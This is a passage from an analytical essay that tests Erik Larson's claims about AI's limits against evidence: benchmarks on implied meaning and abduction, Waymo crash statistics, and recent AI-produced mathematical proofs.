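The first row is less impressive than it looks because two models got every "some" item right without being shown the remark. They already rated "not all" as more likely. Larson would expect this kind of success from a system that relies on frequency.

The last row probably exaggerates the models' weakness. It rests on only 50 items, and people and models were scored differently. People rated each belief from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted an implied meaning as recognized if the ratings were above the raters' own averages. A model had to assign a higher probability to "true" than to "false". For example, one caller's remark, "We're close to the golf course", supposedly implies that the family golfs near home. A person who rates that belief slightly above their own average gets credit for it, but a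 model that assigns it a 45% probability does not.

Cancellation allows a fairer comparison, because there the researchers asked only whether the belief became less likely after the speaker took it back. On the telephone calls, people got 92% right and the best model got 84%.

Arai and Ren tested people and models on questions like the one about feeling cold, each with five possible meanings. On 400 hard items, people scored 88% and the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%. Arai and Ren had picked these items partly because models and people disagreed about them, which guarantees a gap. On the full set of 819, GPT-4o reached 82%. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with the groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but the model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

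Larson's advertising system took an ironic joke about sunscreen literally. In *You Really Didn't Get That?*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a test of 4,735 questions about indirect and playful comments on Chinese social media. Eight language models wrote the questions, and people checked them. The eight models averaged 69% on questions that other models had written, while people got 91% right. Unlike Larson's system, the models often detected the irony, but they misinterpreted what the commenter was doing with it.

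Some of the gap between models and people comes from the prompt. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o did worse than people on irony but matched them when the prompt included Grice's theory. If instructions are enough to close the gap, the model was not missing a kind of inference that only a scientific breakthrough could supply.

Larson's account still fits the pattern in the telephone study, where models match people when a phrase nearly always carries the same implication but do worse when the implication depends on the particular situation. If he is right, this gap should remain as models grow. Researchers can test this by giving the same items to newer models and scoring models and people the same way. Neither Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues nor Arai and Ren tested the strongest models of late 2026. If those models do as well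 as people on new recordings of real conversations, his claim about implied meaning is false.

### Hasselberger's objection

Hasselberger thinks that even a machine that passed such a test would lack something. He argues that people often talk without a fixed goal. If he is right, much of conversation has no right answers, unlike these tests.

In *The New Atlantis*, Hasselberger also discusses concepts such as love, guilt and betrayal. He argues that people know what betrayal is partly because it can happen to them, and that they can understand it more or less deeply. A reader of *Othello* can ask whether Othello loves Desdemona or is only obsessed with her. Hasselberger argues that abduction does not answer this question because no hypothesis about the text would settle it. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland: "The trouble with Artificial Intelligence is that computers don't give a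 damn."

In 2021 Hasselberger used this view to explain why Turing's test, properly done, remained so hard for machines, and why Goostman needed its tricks. The view implies that questions about feelings and experience should expose a machine. Jones and Bergen's interrogators asked about opinions, emotions, humor or experiences in half of the five-minute games, but questions about human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that models imitate such answers easily because people have written so much about being in love.

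Hasselberger can reply that imitating someone who cares is not caring. That may well be true, but then no conversation could prove him wrong, and his view would no longer imply anything about what machines can say. A testable version would concern longer relationships. Friends notice, without being told, what has come to matter to each other, and they change their own plans because of it. If this requires having something at stake, a machine should fail at it over several months, however well it chats. Jones and Bergen's games lasted at most fifteen minutes, which is too short to test this.

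## Rare events on the road and new problems

In the FARSIGHT interview, Larson's second test of intelligence was moving through open, changing surroundings, and he expected machines to fail it for a long time. He said the best robot in the world would cause a traffic accident "within a few minutes" if let loose on any city street. Self-driving cars did quite well in Palo Alto, a small city mapped on a grid, but he thought they were a long way from driving on rural roads, where they would have to rely on their sensors. In April 2026 Larson wrote that self-driving cars still did not "work" and blamed the unsolved grounding problem.

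### Why roads have a long tail

Most driving is routine, and a learning system gets plenty of examples of it, but Larson worries about the rare situations. He mentioned cars that mistook a slightly damaged stop sign for something else and failed to stop, and a system that mistook a school bus for an overpass and tried to drive under it. A car might also mistake leaves blowing across the street for a solid object and slam on the brakes.

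Such rare events can also combine with other features of a scene. The leaves may blow past at dusk, in the rain or in front of a cyclist. If a street scene had twenty features with ten variants each, there would be 10^20 possible scenes, far more than any fleet could encounter. A driver, human or machine, has to cope with nearly all of them without having seen them before.

### Driverless taxis compared with human drivers

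Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. They completed about 51,000 rides a day in California alone in September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

To compare these cars with people, researchers count the crashes that Waymo has to report to the US road safety regulator and estimate how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For an early study of 7.1 million miles, they also corrected for the type of road and vehicle and for unreported human crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so in Larson's example, a taxi that brakes hard for leaves and gets hit from behind would add to Waymo's total.

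*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers both the early study and a larger, peer-reviewed one of 56.7 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives more figures from the larger study. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a separate check based on insurance claims. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study linked to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The last row of the table gives Waymo's own newest figure, which covers the period through June 2026.

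| Miles without a driver | What the researchers counted | Reduction compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes with a reported injury | 80% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for bodily injury | 92% |
| 56.7 million | Suspected serious injuries | 85% |
| About 50 million (independent study) | Crashes | 68% |
| 271 million | Crashes with a serious injury or worse | 95% |

The newest figure is based on few crashes. Waymo says its taxis had 55 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 instead of about 58. Because the count is so small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between about 85% and 99%.

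A good average could still hide failures in rare situations, but the crash rate limits how often those failures could cause crashes. The independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. If something truly odd happens once every thousand miles, and all of Waymo's crashes happened at such moments, the taxis would still have crashed in only about one odd situation in 800. Larson's forecast of an accident within minutes was wrong for city streets.

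### What the crash figures leave out

The cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The figures therefore don't test Larson's forecast about the rural road, which still stands. Results may also differ between cities. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the independent study's result. Waymo had driven 21 million miles there by June 2026, compared with 92 million in Phoenix. A weaker record in Austin would therefore fit Larson's view that these systems depend on familiar conditions, but it could also have other causes, such as different roads.

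A confused car that stops safely also counts as a success in crash figures. Waymo's cars can ask a remote worker to help interpret a scene, and a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed the weakness of this system. The cars normally treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation. According to Waymo, so many cars did this at once that some sat in the road waiting for an answer. Human drivers rarely need outside help at a dead traffic light. In the same month, Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses.

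The success of these taxis is also poor evidence about learning from data alone, because engineers have supplied much else. Lidar measures the distance to a surface by timing the reflections of laser pulses, so it can detect that something solid blocks the road even if the software has never learned what a school bus looks like. Engineers can also use simulation to make rare events common in training and testing, for example by replaying one near miss thousands of times with a faster cyclist or a wetter road. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) already used simulation to assess the company's cars. It covers 6.1 million miles with a trained operator on board and includes collisions that occurred only in simulation.

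Larson can fairly say that people did some of the thinking here, by building the sensors and choosing what to simulate. But he offered driving as a test of what a machine can do, and did not require the machine to learn everything from examples. The frequency argument is also weaker, because how often an event happens on the road no longer determines how often it appears in a system's training.

### Closed worlds and the open world

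Larson never doubted that machines could master games. The rules of Go determine every legal move and who has won, but nobody has listed the possible moves on a street corner, or even which details matter there. In a passage that The New Atlantis quotes, he writes that "Manhattan isn't Atari or Go", and that it isn't a scaled-up version of them either.

The distinction supports Larson's claim, made to FARSIGHT, that induction "can't handle novelty because it's based on prior observation". He cites Copernicus as one example of what people can do. Copernicus put the sun at the center of the planets' motion when plenty of data supported the older view and little yet supported his own.

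Mathematics belongs partly to both sides. Its rules of proof are as fixed as the rules of Go, but there is no list of the definitions and constructions a mathematician might invent.

### A new construction in mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) says came from an unreleased internal model. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science.

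The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles in which constraints link variables in pairs, and the value of one variable in a pair determines the value of the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, the puzzle can be solved easily by trying each value for one variable and following the links. The conjecture states that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where *almost* all the constraints can hold from puzzles where almost none can. If it is true, a fast method for telling them apart would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how rumors of the proof led three computer scientists to rush out a milestone result of their own.

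The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse*, by her husband, Aaronson (2026), includes her first reactions to the AI proof. Proofs in this field often use codes, which write out a value at such length that checking a few places can reveal errors in the whole. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and that it was neither the long code nor the short code, two constructions familiar to specialists. She was scathing about the writing, found many citations irrelevant, and needed AI help to read the paper. The proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the bad writing casts no doubt on the result.

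Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

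As recently as April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* judged that no single new AI result was a "world-beating breakthrough", although some systems could already formulate a conjecture, prove it and check the proof with little human help. One result from that spring bears directly on Larson's point about frequency. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a 1966 problem of Paul Erdős and two colleagues by a method that specialists had overlooked since 1935. A system that only followed the most common approach in the literature would have tried the usual method instead.

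### What trial and error adds

Larson's premise is therefore false if it means that trained systems cannot produce new ideas, but it may still be true if it means only that induction from a fixed body of text cannot produce them. The mathematical results do not test this narrower claim, because today's leading models learn from more than text.

In trial-and-error training, a model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable, and the model tries again. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, learned in a similar way by playing against itself, without studying any human games.

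Search lets a model make more attempts at a problem while it is in use. If a model produces the right idea once in 10,000 tries, 50,000 tries have a 99.3% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.9999^50,000), which a checker can then pick out. If the model trains on that success, the idea becomes more frequent in its data. Larson treats frequencies as a record of the past, but here the system creates some of them itself.

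A proof of a hundred steps with ten options at each has 10^100 possible versions, too many for any computer to try, so search alone is not enough. The model's guesses have to be promising from the start, and Larson regards picking such guesses from a practically infinite range as the core of abduction.

Larson holds that all machine learning is induction, so he could call trial and error a form of induction too. But then induction can produce new ideas. If he excludes trial and error, his argument no longer covers the systems that companies build.

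A better reply for Larson would be that a computer can check a proof by rule, but no program can certify an everyday explanation, such as why Julie is at her desk on a Saturday. *LLMs for theory-building* similarly argues that language models are not very good at deduction or abduction, but that tools such as automated reasoning can make up for the weak deduction.

The reply has some force, because trial-and-error training needs a reliable score. But it also changes the claim, since the limit would then depend on how easily people can check an answer rather than on the kind of inference used to reach it. Such a limit need not be permanent, because experiments can check scientific hypotheses and a skill learned on checkable problems may carry over to others. The best models, after all, answer nearly all the everyday questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

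### Direct tests of abduction

Researchers have also tested abduction directly, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 60 papers, separates generating hypotheses from selecting the best one. Peirce described abduction in both ways. Larson's claim is mainly about generation, so multiple-choice tests, which measure selection, provide little evidence for or against it.

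*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 27 sets of problems. One set gives a model two observations and asks what happened in between. Qwen-3.5-27B, a mid-sized Chinese model, chose the right explanation from a list of options 92% of the time, but when it wrote its own explanations, only 53% passed. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because another model judged each explanation against a reference answer and may have failed good explanations that differed from it.

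Another task in *AbductionBench* tests whether models revise their guesses, as Larson says people do with the wet street. The models received evidence about a cyberattack over four to six turns and named the likely culprit after each turn. They rarely changed their first answer. This supports Larson only weakly, because most of the eight models were small or cheap, and the researchers had turned off their step-by-step reasoning as far as possible for this task. In Hugging Face's *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, where models have to discover a hidden rule by experiment, all of them were also too confident in their hypotheses, which lowered their scores.

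Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) present a harder kind of problem in the Elenchos experiment, described in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*. They start with a formal system such as the lambda calculus, a minimal language for describing computation, and may secretly change one or more of its rules. The model has to decide whether anything has changed and, if so, which rules would explain the difference in behavior. A simpler version would be a calculator that gives 1 for any number times zero. It is easy to see that an answer is wrong, but finding the altered rule requires a hypothesis.

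The models that Steiglechner and colleagues tested, including leading ones, often detected that something had changed but struggled to identify what. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some of them. More time to reason brought only modest gains, though the researchers call this finding preliminary. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models generally did worse at abduction than at deduction on simpler logic problems.

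Elenchos is the best evidence for Larson among these tests, but it does not support his distinction between closed and open worlds. The lambda calculus is as closed a world as Go, so the openness of the real world cannot explain any failures there. A program can also check a proposed set of rules against the system's behavior, so trial-and-error training on such puzzles might improve the scores considerably. We would not expect that improvement if machines were incapable of abduction in principle.

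### Real or apparent abduction

Better scores would not convince everyone. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models have a "stochastic core" and only an "abductive appearance". In one example, Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilled cup of coffee. A model suggests that he slipped or fainted, and ranks slipping as more likely. Floridi and colleagues think it has reproduced the form of explanations that people have written, without checking any explanation against the world. They suggest that a model that outperforms people may have been trained on many similar problems.

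Their argument conflicts with one of their own examples. They accept that a Bayesian network effectively infers the best explanation when it computes the most probable cause of a patient's symptoms. So a process can run on probabilities and still infer the best explanation, and the "stochastic core" of a language model does not rule out such inference.

Floridi and colleagues divide inquiry into discovery, where people come up with hypotheses, and justification, where they test them. The remaining objection is their claim that language models seem to do only the first. But coming up with hypotheses is what Peirce usually meant by abduction, and it is the step that Larson said nobody knew how to program. In mathematics, engineers have also added the testing by connecting models to Lean. Floridi and colleagues say that adding an "abduction engine" to a model would only confirm their view, since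 it would mean that the model needed help. But if every improvement counts as help, no future system could prove them wrong.

A fairer test would use cases where the familiar explanation is wrong. For example, if the floor under Bob is dry and the coffee has spread only around him, he must have fallen before the coffee reached the floor, so he did not slip on it. A model that copies common stories would still tend to produce the explanation that he slipped on the coffee, while one that reasons from the evidence would reject it.

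One such puzzle proves little, because detective stories are full of them. Researchers would need many, set in invented worlds whose rules nobody had written down before the model was trained. The model would have to propose an explanation, choose an experiment that could prove it wrong, predict the result and revise the explanation if the prediction failed. Errors that cluster where the familiar story suggests the wrong answer would support Floridi and colleagues. If the model did as well as people throughout, it could not have done so by copying a written explanation.

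Researchers could also look inside the model, as Salimi, Parnian and colleagues recommend in their survey. If they found and altered the part of the network that represents "Bob slipped", the model's other predictions about the kitchen should change to match. If only the wording of its explanation changed, the explanation would not reflect how the model made those predictions.
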